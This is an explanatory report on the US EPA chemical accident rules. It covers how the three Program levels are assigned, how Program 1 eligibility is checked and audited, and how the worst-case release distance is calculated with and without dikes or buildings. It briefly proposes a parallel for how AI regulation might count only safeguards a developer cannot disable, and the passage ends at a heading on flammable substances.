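# Passive and active safeguards in the US chemical accident rules, and the case for a similar line in AI rules

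## How the US chemical accident rules are built

The Risk Management Program is a set of US federal rules meant to stop accidents at chemical sites from harming people who live nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the rules under section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, and they are published as Part 68 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply to sites that hold enough of a dangerous chemical, including refineries, chemical plants, water treatment plants, cold storage warehouses and farm suppliers. By the EPA's count, about 131 million people live within three miles of such a site.

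The duties differ widely between sites. An operator has very few for a process whose worst accident would reach nobody outside the fence. When estimating how far that accident would reach, the operator may count a wall around a tank but not a spray system that a person or device has to start. When deciding which AI developers have heavier duties, regulators could similarly count only safeguards that a developer cannot simply switch off.

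### What Congress asked for

Congress added section 112(r) to the Clean Air Act in 1990, six years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The section deals with sudden releases, while much of the Act deals with pollution that sites give off day after day. EPA set up the Program in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996), which described the aim as preventing sudden releases and limiting the damage from those that still happen, with most of the effort going to the chemicals that pose the greatest risk.

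The section places a general duty of safety on companies that handle extremely hazardous substances. It also required EPA to publish a list of chemicals with a threshold quantity for each, and then to write "reasonable regulations" for prevention, detection and response "to the greatest extent practicable". Much of the later argument over the rules concerns the tension between those two phrases. At a minimum, every site above a threshold has to prepare a risk management plan with a hazard assessment, an accident history, a prevention program and a response program. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to amend the rules, points out that Congress also let the agency distinguish between sites by size, location and type of operation. That permission is the basis for the three levels of duty.

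In the same 1990 law, Congress told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, to write a companion standard. OSHA issued it in 1992 as the Process Safety Management standard. The two agencies must coordinate, and EPA's strictest level of requirements nearly copies OSHA's standard.

A listed chemical is a toxic or flammable substance that EPA has named in the rules. Its threshold quantity is the amount above which the rules apply, such as 2,500 pounds for chlorine or 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia. A covered process is any activity at a site, including storage, that holds more than the threshold quantity. For example, a town waterworks might disinfect its water with chlorine from one-ton cylinders. Each cylinder holds 2,000 pounds, so the rules apply if the waterworks keeps two side by side but not if it has only one.

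The worst-case release scenario is a calculation that EPA prescribes. The operator assumes that the largest single vessel or pipe fails in weather that disperses the release poorly, and works out how far the harm would extend. For the waterworks, that means one full cylinder of chlorine emptying on a still night. The scenario covers only the worst single failure, so it does not include both cylinders failing at once, which would be worse.

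A mitigation system is anything that limits a release once it has started. For example, a low wall around a heating-oil tank keeps the oil from spreading if the tank splits. The wall works without power or anyone on site, so it counts as passive. A sprinkler is active because it needs water pressure and a valve that opens.

Once the operator has done this work, it files the plan with EPA and renews it at least every five years. A site with several covered processes submits one plan for all of them, as the state regulator's guide, Rhode Island DEM's *RMP Program Elements*, explains. The plan is a summary. It covers what an accident could do, what the site does to prevent one and what happens if one occurs. State and local governments can see all of it electronically; the public can see everything except the analysis of offsite consequences. (The plan and the Program share the abbreviation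 RMP, which makes the official documents harder to read than they need to be.)

EPA wanted the worst case on file so that officials and residents would know about local hazards and work with industry to reduce them. It wrote in 1996 that regulation alone would not guarantee safety. From the start, EPA has also used the scenario to sort processes into levels of duty, so the choice of which safeguards count in the scenario affects which duties apply to a process.

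### The three Programs

EPA published its first draft of the rules in 1993 and received about 770 written comments. In March 1995 it asked for public comment on several further questions, including whether sites that pose different levels of hazard should face different requirements. The final rule of June 1996 set three levels of requirements, which EPA named Programs 1, 2 and 3. An operator assigns each process to a Program separately, so one site can have processes in all three.

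The table shows the structure EPA set in 1996, which remains broadly in place. A public receptor is a place outside the site where the public may be exposed, such as a home, school or park. An alternative release scenario is a second, less severe accident that the operator must model.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which processes | No public receptor within reach of the worst-case release; no accident with offsite consequences in five years; emergency response coordinated with local responders | Any process that fits neither Program 1 nor Program 3 | Not eligible for Program 1, and either subject to OSHA's standard or in a named industry such as pulp, oil refining or chlorine manufacture |
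| Hazard assessment | Worst-case scenario and five-year accident history | The same, plus alternative scenarios | As Program 2 |
| Management system | None | Documented | Documented |
| Prevention program | Certificate that no additional steps are needed | Seven elements | Twelve elements |
| Emergency response | Coordinate with local responders | Coordinate; also a full response program if the site's own staff respond to releases | As Program 2 |

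The programs differ most in the prevention row. Program 2's seven elements are safety information, a hazard review, operating procedures, training, maintenance, incident investigation, and compliance audits. Program 3 has fuller versions of those and adds five more: review of any change to the process, review before start-up, contractor oversight, employee participation, and permits for "hot work" such as welding.

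The owners of two identical tanks of the same listed chemical can have different duties if one tank is miles from anywhere and the other is across the road from a school. The owner of the remote tank runs the worst-case calculation, checks the accident record, talks to the local fire service, signs a certificate and files the paperwork. If the tank by the school falls in Program 3, its owner does all the filing too, but must also study systematically what could go wrong, write procedures and train people in them, inspect the equipment, investigate incidents and audit all of this. Any change to the process needs a review, and welders need a permit before starting work.

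The remote tank is still regulated. Under EPA's rules, a process that qualifies for Program 1 is placed there rather than in Program 3, even if OSHA's standard covers it. But Program 1 lifts only EPA's duties. OSHA's duties, which consist of nearly the same twelve elements, still apply, as does the statute's general duty of safety. For a process regulated by both agencies, Program 1 therefore reduces the duties by less than the table suggests. The reduction is largest where OSHA's standard does not apply.

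### How many facilities the rules reach

In its March 2026 *Fact Sheet*, EPA put the number of regulated facilities at about 11,500. The 2026 proposal gives more exact figures of 12,396 in 2014 and 11,510 in 2023. EPA had originally expected far more, estimating in 1996 that the rules would cover about 66,000 "sources" (the Clean Air Act's word for sites).

Part of that gap comes from a change in coverage, so it doesn't show that five sites in six made themselves safe enough to leave. In 1996 EPA refused to exempt flammable substances used as fuel, and its list of affected businesses included propane retailers. The rules now exclude flammable substances that a site uses as fuel or that a retail facility holds for sale. That exclusion removes many small sites that the early estimate would have included, though it may not explain the whole difference.

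These are also counts of facilities, but the duties apply to individual processes. A refinery with one Program 1 process and a dozen Program 3 processes counts once. The totals therefore don't measure how many processes have the lightest duties, or how many of those qualified because the operator counted a passive safeguard such as a dike.

### The 2024 amendments and the 2026 proposal

The basic structure has lasted since 1996, but the duties inside Programs 2 and 3 have become politically contested. EPA added requirements in January 2017, but most never took effect, according to its page for the *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). It rescinded or modified several in 2019, then restored many and added others in March 2024. Some states and industry groups challenged the 2024 amendments in court, in cases that *RMP Rulemaking Redux - Again*, by the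 law firm Beveridge & Diamond, lists under *State of Oklahoma v. EPA*. In March 2025, under a new administration, EPA announced that it was reconsidering the amendments.

The most expensive of the 2024 requirements concerns safer technology. Refineries and chemical manufacturers with Program 3 processes must examine whether they could use less hazardous substances or designs, and must also consider passive, active and procedural measures. Some of these sites must also put measures in place: those within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant with a covered process, refineries that use hydrogen fluoride in a process called alkylation, and those with a recent reportable accident. Each must adopt at least one passive measure, an inherently safer design, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduces the risk at least as much as a passive one would. EPA therefore accepts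 active equipment here if the operator can show equivalence, which it does not do in the worst-case calculation.

Other requirements added in 2024 include root-cause analysis after accidents, outside audits of sites that have had one, backup power for monitoring equipment, and employee participation in Program 2. As of early December 2026, these requirements are in the rules, but operators do not have to comply with most of them until 10 May 2027.

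On 24 February 2026, EPA proposed to undo or soften many of these changes. Existing sites would no longer have to analyse or adopt safer technology, and only new Program 3 processes would need the analysis. EPA expects the proposal to save industry between $235 million and $240 million a year at a 3% discount rate, with about 70% of the savings coming from dropping the duty to adopt safer technology. EPA also proposed either abolishing the requirement for outside audits or keeping it for ten years for sites with two accidents in five years.

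The agency's main argument is that accidents were already falling. Regulated facilities reported 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023. There were fewer facilities by 2023, but the rate still fell from about 12 accidents per thousand facilities to about 7. This supports the claim that many sites had working prevention programs before 2024. It provides very little evidence about whether the 2024 additions would help, because the figures end before EPA adopted them.

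Opponents of revising EPA's 2024 rule point to the accidents that still happen. The environmental law group Earthjustice, in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, counts more than 2,800 incidents at covered facilities since 2004, with 113 deaths. A coalition of states argues in comments published by the California Attorney General's Office (2026) that EPA has not shown a sufficient basis for the revision.

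The proposed text does not amend subpart B, the part of the rules that matters most for the comparison with AI. Subpart B contains the hazard assessment, which includes the worst-case scenario. The proposal amends the general provisions, the prevention programs for Programs 2 and 3, and the parts on emergency response, the filed plan and public information. In a statement about children's health, EPA notes that the action "does not directly address hazard assessments".

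The proposal would change only the numbering in the Program 1 provisions. The paragraph with the eligibility tests would move from 68.10(j) to 68.10(l) with its wording unchanged, and EPA would correct the cross-references, including one in the certificate that Program 1 operators sign. The proposal would also change the general definitions of "natural hazard" and "retail facility". The new definition of "retail facility" could change which sites the rules cover, but neither definition would change which safeguards an operator may count.

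EPA extended the comment period to 11 May 2026 in a further *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* notice (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in August that it expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). None had appeared by early December, so the 2024 amendments remain the law. The final rule may differ from the proposal, but US agencies generally have to give the public fair notice of possible changes. A new test for Program 1, or a new list of safeguards that count in the worst case, would therefore most likely need its own proposal.

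## Program 1: who qualifies for the lightest duties, and how that is checked

A covered process has to meet three conditions to qualify for Program 1. They are in paragraph 68.10(j) of the rules, and eCFR's *§ 68.10 Applicability* has the current wording. (The eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations, which it updates continuously.) In plainer words, the conditions are:

1. In the five years before the operator submits its plan, no release from the process has caused a death or injury offsite, or response or restoration work at an environmental receptor offsite. The harm may come from the chemical itself, from whatever it reacts to form, or from the blast or heat of an explosion or fire.
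2. The distance to endpoint in the worst-case release scenario is shorter than the distance to any public receptor.
3. The operator has coordinated its emergency response procedures with local planning and response organisations.

An endpoint is a level of concentration, blast or heat set by the rules. The distance to endpoint is how far a release travels before it weakens to that level. An environmental receptor is a natural area such as a national park, a forest or a wildlife refuge.

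EPA put the Program 1 conditions in 68.10(b) in 1996. Later amendments moved them to 68.10(g) and then to 68.10(j), but many EPA help pages still cite (b). The rule's paragraphs on Programs 2 and 3 still refer to (g) for these conditions, although (g) is now a list of compliance dates.

### Who counts as the public

The distance condition depends heavily on what counts as a public receptor. The definition, which EPA's *Are roads considered public receptors?* quotes in full, covers offsite homes, schools, hospitals, parks and recreational areas. It also covers offsite industrial, commercial and office buildings, so a neighbouring factory counts too. The public must be able to occupy the place without restriction by the site, but occasional use is enough because the definition says "at any time". A playing field used only on Saturdays is therefore a public receptor.

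Roads are not on the list of places that count. A process could still be in Program 1 even if a chlorine cloud could drift across a busy highway in the worst case, provided no listed place lay within reach. The site's own workers, whose protection is OSHA's responsibility, don't count either, because the definition is limited to offsite places.

Section 68.3 of the rules defines "offsite" to include land inside the property line where the public has routine and unrestricted access. EPA's *Are on-site areas with unrestricted access considered public receptors?* gives the example of a baseball field on company land that anyone may use. The field is offsite under that definition, and because it is also a recreational area, it counts as a public receptor.

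The eligibility rules for Program 1 give wildlife less protection than people. In 1996 EPA decided that a process could qualify even with an environmental receptor within its worst-case distance, because the agency had very little data on how sudden releases affect the environment and the endpoints were based on human toxicity. A process whose worst case would reach a wildlife refuge can therefore be in Program 1 until a release forces a clean-up there. The operator only has to list such places in its plan.

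Coordination with local responders is the easiest condition to meet, and the requirements depend on the chemical. If a site holds toxic substances and its staff won't respond to a release themselves, the local emergency planning committee must include the site in the community's emergency plan. If it holds only flammable substances, the operator arranges the response with the local fire department.

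### Cases near the line

Several of EPA's short published answers to operators' questions concern processes that only just pass or fail. In *Assigning program level 1 if a public receptors is just beyond distance*, the worst-case distance to endpoint is 0.30 miles and the nearest public receptor is 0.32 miles away. The process passes if the operator can document the difference. EPA advises choosing the higher Program level if a US Geological Survey map cannot distinguish the two distances, but adds that the Survey's most detailed maps can. The gap of about 100 feet is a little over a millimetre on those maps.

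The dispersion model is a bigger problem than map accuracy. EPA says in the same answer that such models give estimates, and that the true distance could be shorter or longer. If the model were off by a tenth in either direction, the endpoint could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.33 miles out, so the receptor could be inside or outside that distance. The rules add no safety margin for this error and instead rely on pessimistic inputs, which should make the estimated distance too long more often than too short.

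Another operator had an accident with offsite consequences three years ago, and has since cut the amount of chemical it stores so that its worst-case release would reach nobody. Under EPA's *Can a process qualify for Program 1*, the process still can't qualify until five years after the accident. In 1996, several commenters asked EPA to let operators in this situation stay eligible if they documented the changes, but EPA refused.

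A newly built process has no accident history, and according to EPA's *Can a newly-constructed process that has no accident history qualify* it is eligible for Program 1 immediately. If the operator with the reduced inventory built an identical process next door holding the same amount, the new one would be in Program 1 and the old one would have to wait two more years, although both pose the same hazard. One defence of the wait is that EPA should not accept a new calculation on trust from an operator whose process has recently hurt someone offsite. But the wait also weakens the incentive to reduce inventory, which EPA names as one of the improvements that the accident condition should encourage.

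Operators also cannot split a process to get part of it into Program 1. If a process consists of several connected units and storage vessels, and only some of them would qualify on their own, EPA assigns the whole process the highest Program level that applies to any part of it. Without that rule, an operator could move much of a hazardous plant into the lightest category without changing the plant itself.

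### Why a harmless worst case removes the prevention duties

None of the three conditions concerns how well the operator runs the process. An operator that trains its workers poorly and neglects its valves can qualify if its tank is remote enough. EPA defended this in 1996 with an argument about what prevention could achieve.

Program 1 exempts every site in it from additional prevention measures, whatever the site's condition. EPA accepted that this exemption is "only categorically justifiable if such measures would not reduce offsite impact". It then paired the distance condition with a deliberately conservative worst-case release. If even that release would affect no member of the public, a smaller or better-contained one is unlikely to. More prevention would then bring the public no benefit, so EPA saw no reason to require it.

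This argument doesn't depend on how often accidents happen. A tank that leaks every year is treated the same as one that has never leaked, as long as no leak from either could reach anyone. The regulator therefore doesn't have to estimate how likely an accident is, which is very hard. When EPA was deciding how to separate Program 2 from Program 3, commenters proposed risk formulas based on population density, quantity, toxicity, process conditions and other factors. EPA replied that it knew of no generally accepted way to combine them. For Program 1, EPA doesn't need such a formula, only the distance a release could travel and a map showing whether anyone is within it.

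The Program 1 test is reliable only if the worst-case scenario is close to a true upper limit. The scenario covers only a single failure, so an earthquake that split three tanks at once could send the chemical further than calculated. EPA's wording leaves some room for this, since the agency concluded only that no impact is "likely" from any other release.

One commenter called the scenario unrealistic and said it was unreasonable to use it as the entry test. Commenters generally thought that few sites, if any, would qualify. But the argument for the exemption depends on a pessimistic scenario. If EPA had used a typical accident instead, a process could pass while larger releases remained possible, and the public would lose the protection of training or maintenance that might prevent some of them. Other commenters suggested that only sites threatening "considerable" harm should fail the test.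 EPA also rejected this, reasoning that where some harm is possible, cheap measures such as extra training may be worth requiring.

Two of the 57 commenters on the question objected to having levels at all. They argued that the Clean Air Act requires a full prevention program at every covered site and that Congress had considered and rejected exemptions. EPA answered that Congress had told it to take account of differences between sites. It also said it had exempted nobody, since every covered process still appears in a plan with hazard, prevention and response information. EPA's first argument is stronger than its second, because the prevention information for a Program 1 process amounts to a signed statement that no more prevention is necessary.

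EPA also refused to put whole industries in Program 1, although commenters had asked it to do so for ammonia refrigeration, fertiliser retailers and all flammable substances, among others. Whether a site qualifies depends on its surroundings. The industry said that a typical fertiliser retailer handles 200 tons of ammonia, 40 times the threshold quantity. EPA thought that some very isolated retailers might qualify but that most would fall in Program 2. It thought sites with flammable substances were more likely to qualify, because the blast from an explosion generally weakens to its endpoint within a shorter distance than a toxic cloud does.

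### What five years without an accident shows

EPA kept the accident condition, although some commenters argued in 1996 that it was redundant because, if the worst case reaches nobody, no accident should hurt anyone offsite. EPA's reason was that the worst case is a calculation, and a past accident can be "a reality check on the theoretical modeling". An accident can also show whether a dike or a tank's fill limit worked as the operator assumed. If a release has injured a neighbour whom the model placed out of range, the model or its inputs are wrong.

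A clean five-year record is weak evidence that a facility is safe, because even accident-prone facilities will usually have one. According to *Improvements Needed in EPA Training and Oversight for Risk Management Program Inspections* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2013), 323 of 12,774 active facilities reported accidents between October 2008 and March 2012. More than 97% therefore reported none in three and a half years. At that rate, an average facility has about a 96% chance of five years without an accident, and a facility five times as accident-prone has about an 83% chance. These counts include accidents that hurt only workers, which do not affect Program 1 eligibility, so even more facilities would pass the accident condition.

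EPA agreed in the same 1996 document that serious accidents are infrequent even at sites with poor safety practices, when it explained why it had used the records of whole industries to pick out Program 3 processes. A single site's record was therefore a poor guide to its hazards. Program 1's accident condition is useful mainly when a process fails it, and by then somebody offsite has been hurt or a natural area has needed a clean-up.

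The condition also covers fewer kinds of harm than the five-year accident history that every operator files. EPA's *Differences in accident history between Program 1 eligibility and the hazard assessment* explains that the filed history includes onsite deaths and injuries, property damage, evacuations and sheltering in place (staying indoors). Only offsite death, offsite injury and environmental response or restoration count against Program 1 eligibility. EPA's *Program 1 Five-year Accident History and Hazard Assessment Differences* notes that a process can therefore be in Program 1 and still have had an accident that its operator must report, such as an explosion that killed two workers but had no effects offsite.

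EPA requires operators to report onsite accidents because they indicate safety problems that could later cause harm offsite, yet it treats those accidents as irrelevant to whether a process qualifies for Program 1. These positions are consistent only if the worst-case calculation is right, since it is supposed to show that no failure of the process can harm the public, however badly the process is run. The accident condition tests that calculation only against releases that have already caused harm offsite.

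EPA's draft would also have disqualified a process after people had evacuated or sheltered in place. Some commenters objected that many companies and emergency responders evacuate people as a precaution in minor incidents. EPA dropped both criteria because operators might have stopped reporting releases, and because a manager or fire chief might have hesitated to evacuate the neighbouring streets during an incident, knowing that the order would disqualify the process.

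A process that caused an evacuation but no injury can therefore stay in Program 1, unless officials moved people because they feared exposure at the endpoint level. In that case, EPA reasoned, public receptors must lie within the worst-case distance, so the process fails the distance condition. This is logical, but it depends heavily on how people later describe the officials' fear. A fire chief who clears a street at night may have no measurement of the gas and may not know the endpoint. If the operator's model puts the street out of range, the operator can call the evacuation purely precautionary and so dismiss evidence that might have counted against the model.

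EPA still seems to have made the better choice. An evacuation is weak evidence about the model, and a rule that discouraged evacuations could get people killed. EPA pointed residents or planners who are still worried after an evacuation to the federal law on emergency planning and the public's right to know about chemicals, which lets local planning committees demand information from a site.

### How an operator claims Program 1, and how it loses it

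The operator decides for itself that a process qualifies, without having to wait for EPA to agree. Under eCFR's *§ 68.12 General requirements*, the operator's plan must include the worst-case scenario, the accident history and a signed certificate.

EPA prescribes the wording of the certificate. The signer states that the worst-case distance is less than the distance to the nearest public receptor, that no release in the past five years caused the listed offsite harms, and that "No additional measures are necessary to prevent offsite impacts from accidental releases." The signer certifies this only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after reasonable inquiry". A signer can therefore make an honest mistake without signing a false certificate, but the process would still be in the wrong Program.

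The certificate also includes a warning that public emergency responders should not enter the area within the worst-case distance except as arranged with the site's emergency contact. The distance condition does not account for people who arrive after the accident starts, such as firefighters, so the warning and the coordination condition protect them from the release instead.

Program 1 requires more paperwork than the other levels in one respect. EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed and documented* explains that an operator must report a worst case for every Program 1 process. The operator can usually report one scenario for toxic substances and one for flammables to cover all its Program 2 and 3 processes, adding others only if they would affect different public receptors. An operator claiming Program 1 for six processes must therefore show separately for each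 one that nobody is in range.

The operator must show that the process is eligible each time it submits a plan, so at least every five years it has to supply current worst-case data and a new certificate. EPA said in 1996 that eligibility "is not a one-time exercise". If a process stops meeting the conditions between plans, paragraph 68.10(m) requires the operator to comply with the new Program level and update its plan. In 1996, EPA gave the deadline for the revised plan as six months after the change.

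A process can stop qualifying for Program 1 even if the operator changes nothing about it. If somebody builds a house within the worst-case distance of the remote tank in the previous section, the tank no longer qualifies, because there is now a public receptor in range. The operator is responsible for noticing the construction, and may well miss it if they last checked the map four years ago.

Officials can check little of this from the filed plan alone. EPA wanted the plan to be brief, and in 1996 it was considering a form of tick boxes, yes-or-no answers and numbers, with the supporting documents kept at the site. The plan shows the distance an operator claims, but to find out whether the dike used to calculate it exists and is as big as the operator assumed, officials have to request the documents or visit the site. Neighbours might be the first to notice a missing dike or a new house,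 but EPA restricts access to the offsite consequence analysis, so they may not know what the operator assumed.

### How often anyone looks

The rules require EPA, or a state or local agency that has taken over the program, to audit plans periodically and demand revisions where necessary. EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Can Improve Implementation of the Risk Management Program* (2009) found that more than 65% of active facilities had not had an on-site inspection or audit since the program began in 1999. EPA had not inspected or audited 296 of the 493 facilities on its high-risk list. Of those 296, 151 could each affect at least 100,000 people in a worst-case accident.

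Some plans were also overdue for renewal. In March 2008, 664 facilities, about 5% of the total, had missed the five-year deadline for resubmitting them, and 452 of these were more than two years late. Some had closed without telling EPA. If a Program 1 process was still running, a missed renewal would mean that nobody had certified its distance or accident record for more than five years.

The watchdog also found 48 facilities in three states that reported large amounts of covered chemicals under other laws but had filed no plan. It called them potential non-filers because the amount in any one process might have been below the threshold. State air permits should have provided a second check, because permitting agencies must verify that a covered site has filed. The watchdog interviewed staff in four states and found that none verified this independently, since two accepted the facility's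 word and two did not ask.

By 2010, EPA had set its regional offices a target of inspecting 5% of their facilities a year, or each facility once in 20 years on average. From fiscal year 2011, a quarter of the inspections had to be at high-risk facilities. If high-risk facilities still made up about 4% of the total, as in 2007, an ordinary facility could expect an inspection roughly once in 25 years, and its operator would sign about five certificates between inspections.

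A site with only Program 1 processes will almost never count as high-risk. EPA classed a facility as high-risk if its worst case could affect more than 100,000 people, if it had had a significant accidental release in the past five years, or if it scored at least 25 on a hazard index. A Program 1 operator reports no public receptors in range of the worst case, so the site never meets the population criterion. The index counts how many times the threshold quantity of each chemical must be doubled to reach the amount on site, then adds up the counts. A site with a single chemical would need more than 33 million times the threshold to score 25, so in practice only sites with many chemicals reach that score.

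Sending scarce inspectors where the most people are at risk is sensible, but the population figure comes from the operator's own worst-case calculation. An operator that understates the distance, by mistake or otherwise, gets lighter duties and is less likely to be visited by an inspector who could find the error.

Inspections also were not always thorough. In 2013 the EPA Office of Inspector General reported that 15 of EPA's 45 inspectors held credentials without documents showing they had met the minimum training requirements, and that six of 12 supervisors had not met theirs. EPA had set no minimum scope for an inspection. Most inspection reports did not explain how far the inspector had examined each part of a process, so a later reader could not tell whether anyone had rerun the worst-case calculation or measured a dike. EPA has since dealt with the training problem, according to the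 Office's 2016 report, *EPA Has Developed Measures to Improve Training for Risk Management Program Inspectors*.

When inspectors examine the hazard assessment, they find errors. *EPA RMP Citations @ chemical manufacturer (Peracetic acid & $59K)*, a settlement reposted by the process-safety website SAFTENG, followed an inspection in May 2014. EPA alleged, among other things, that the company had based its worst case on its whole inventory of peracetic acid instead of the largest amount in a single vessel. That error makes the worst case too big, so it could keep a process out of Program 1 but could not get one in. The dangerous mistakes are those that make the worst case too small, such as leaving out the largest vessel or counting a wall that isn't there.

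The other settlement concerns a process's Program level. EPA inspected an aerosol adhesive plant in August 2022 and stated in the agreement, which SAFTENG's *EPA RMP Citations @ aerosol propelled adhesive facility (LPG/Butane & $100K)* reproduces, that the plant's process did not meet the conditions in 68.10(j). The company's own hazard assessment had identified public receptors within the distance to the flammable endpoint. OSHA's standard also covered the process, which put it in Program 3. EPA could determine the level without new modelling because the company had already recorded the receptors. EPA would find it much harder to catch an operator that had calculated too short a distance.

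It is unclear how common such cases are. The inspector general's 2009 and 2013 reviews covered missing plans, missed inspections and inspector training, but neither was designed to measure how many processes were in the wrong Program.

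## The worst-case calculation and what a dike or a building changes in it

An operator can work out the worst-case distance to endpoint with a calculator and the formulas and tables in EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009). EPA (1999) lists the properties of each chemical in separate appendices. EPA also offers free software that does the same calculations, and operators may use another dispersion model if it meets certain conditions. The California Unified Program's training slides, *CalARP Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2025), cover both EPA's software and ALOHA, a more detailed model.

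### What the operator has to assume

The operator starts with the largest quantity of the chemical in any single vessel or pipe, and may account for a written limit on how full the tank can be. It assumes that all of this escapes and calculates the release rate into the air, in pounds per minute. Then it looks up the distance to endpoint for that rate. For a toxic chemical, the endpoint is roughly the concentration below which a short exposure should not cause serious injury. If a Program 1 process holds several listed chemicals, the operator reports the one with the greatest distance.

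EPA says the release "is simply assumed to take place", so the operator doesn't have to say how the tank could fail or how likely that is. Thicker steel, better valves and a well-trained crew therefore don't shorten the distance. The operator can shorten it by holding less of the chemical, switching to one that is less toxic or evaporates less readily, or putting a passive barrier around the tank.

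EPA also requires the calculation to assume a wind speed of 1.5 metres per second (3.4 miles per hour, a brisk walking pace) and "F stability", a very stable state of the air typical of clear, calm nights. In these conditions a cloud mixes slowly with the air above it, so it stays concentrated for longer. An operator that uses its own model may assume weather that disperses the cloud faster only if local records show that conditions were never as bad as EPA's in the previous three years. The calculation must also assume that the release starts at ground level.

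The operator chooses between two kinds of terrain, which the rules call "rural" and "urban". These names refer to obstacles, not population, so a plant in a remote forest is "urban" because trees stir the air and dilute the cloud. This report calls the two kinds open and obstructed sites. For the same release, the calculated distance on an obstructed site is often about half that on an open one, so this choice can matter as much as a safeguard.

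### A toxic gas: one ton of chlorine

For a toxic gas, the operator assumes that the whole quantity escapes in ten minutes:

QR = QS ÷ 10

Here QR is the release rate in pounds per minute and QS is the quantity in pounds. If the gas escapes inside a building, the operator may multiply the result by 0.55:

QR = (QS ÷ 10) × 0.55

For the waterworks with two chlorine cylinders, the worst case is that one cylinder releases all of its 2,000 pounds. Outdoors, the release rate is 200 pounds per minute, and EPA's chlorine table gives a distance of 3.0 miles on an open site and 1.3 miles on an obstructed one. In a building, the rate falls to 110 pounds per minute. The nearest row in the table is 100 pounds per minute, which gives 2.2 and 0.9 miles.

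If the waterworks is on an open site and the nearest house is 2.5 miles away, storing the cylinders outdoors puts the house within the worst-case distance and the process in Program 2 or 3. Storing them in a building shortens that distance enough to leave the house out of range, so the process qualifies for Program 1 if it meets the other conditions.

But few waterworks are 2.5 miles from the nearest house. If the house were half a mile away, the process would not qualify for Program 1 with or without the building. The building cuts the release rate by 45% but the distance by only about 27%, because a cloud dilutes as it spreads. To bring the distance on an open site down to half a mile, the release rate would have to be about 5 pounds per minute, 97.5% lower than outdoors. EPA therefore expects that processes with toxic gases will seldom qualify.

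The 0.55 factor applies to a fully enclosed space that is not airtight and is directly next to the outside air. EPA suggests site-specific modelling for other spaces. An interior room might justify a lower factor, and a room whose doors or windows could be open needs a higher one. The operator should not count the building as reducing the release if the force of the release might break it open, or if workers also handle the chemical outside. Read strictly, the last condition would rule out the 2.2-mile figure for a waterworks that unloads its cylinders in an open yard.

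A dike would not change the worst-case calculation for these cylinders, because the chlorine in them is liquid only under pressure and the operator has to treat it as a gas. For chlorine kept liquid only by refrigeration, EPA's *Worst-case release scenarios with gases liquified by refrigeration* allows an operator to treat a release as an evaporating pool if a passive system would hold it more than 1 cm deep.

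A dike can greatly reduce the worst-case result. In EPA's example, a refrigerated tank holding 50,000 pounds of chlorine sits inside a dike of 275 square feet. Spilled chlorine would boil off the pool at 73 pounds per minute. Without the dike, the operator would have to assume a release of 5,000 pounds per minute. On an open site, the distance from the chlorine table is about 1.8 miles with the dike and 14 miles without it.

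### A toxic liquid: ten cubic metres of acrylonitrile

A spilled liquid harms people offsite only as fast as it evaporates, and that depends on the area of the pool. The operator assumes that the whole tank spills at once onto a flat surface that absorbs nothing, and that the liquid spreads until it is 1 cm deep. If a dike stops it from spreading that far, the operator uses the area inside the dike instead. The formulas for a liquid at 25°C are:

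A = QS × DF (the area of a pool 1 cm deep, in square feet)

QR = 1.4 × LFA × A

DF is a density factor and LFA measures how readily the liquid evaporates. Both come from the appendices. The factor of 1.4 accounts for the wind and is the wind speed, 1.5 metres per second, raised to the power 0.78.

Suppose a site stores acrylonitrile, a toxic liquid used to make plastics and fibres, in two connected tanks of 10 cubic metres each. At EPA's density factor of 0.61, each tank holds about 17,500 pounds, so it takes both to exceed the 20,000-pound threshold, but only one fails in the worst case. With no dike, its 10 cubic metres spread to a depth of 1 cm and cover 1,000 square metres, or about 10,760 square feet. The LFA is 0.018, so the release rate is 1.4 × 0.018 × 10,760, or about 270 pounds per minute.

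If a dike encloses 100 square metres around the tank, the liquid pools 10 cm deep instead of 1 cm and has a tenth of the surface area. The release rate also falls to a tenth, or 27 pounds per minute.

The operator also needs to know how long the release lasts, which is the quantity divided by the rate. The open pool evaporates in about 65 minutes, and the pool in the dike takes nearly 11 hours. EPA has one set of tables for releases of up to ten minutes and another, based on a one-hour release, for anything longer. The operator therefore uses the same one-hour tables for both pools.

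The tables don't have a column for acrylonitrile's exact endpoint of 0.076 milligrams per litre, so the operator uses the nearest, 0.075. The results are:

| One 10 m³ tank of acrylonitrile | Release rate (pounds per minute) | Distance, open site (miles) | Distance, obstructed site (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dike | 270 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 m² dike, wall only 5 cm high | 160 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 m² dike that holds the whole spill | 27 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
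| The same dike inside a building | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the nearest house is 2 miles away across open country, the dike that holds the whole spill moves the process into Program 1. If the house is 1 mile away, the dike isn't enough by itself, but a dike inside a building is.

A dike's height matters as well as its area, as the row for the low wall shows. A wall 5 cm high would hold only half the spill. The operator has to assume that the other 5 cubic metres run over the top and spread 1 cm deep across another 500 square metres, for a total pool of 600 square metres. The low wall encloses the same area as the full-height dike but reduces the open-site distance by only about a quarter.

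When a liquid spills inside a building, the operator may assume that only 10% of the vapour escapes, compared with 55% for a gas, because indoor air barely moves and the pool evaporates slowly. The same cautions about open doors and interior rooms apply. If the floor is smaller than the area the pool would otherwise cover, the building also limits the size of the pool, as a dike would.

Heat, by contrast, raises the release rate. The operator has to use the highest daily temperature of the past three years or the process temperature, whichever is higher, although those who use the guidance may take 25°C as the outdoor temperature. In one of EPA's examples, a pool of bromine evaporates 50% faster at 35°C than at 25°C. The increase is larger for a hot process. For acrylonitrile near its boiling point, the evaporation factor is 0.11 instead of 0.018, so the release rate is about six times as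 high.

### Flammable substances and the 1999 change

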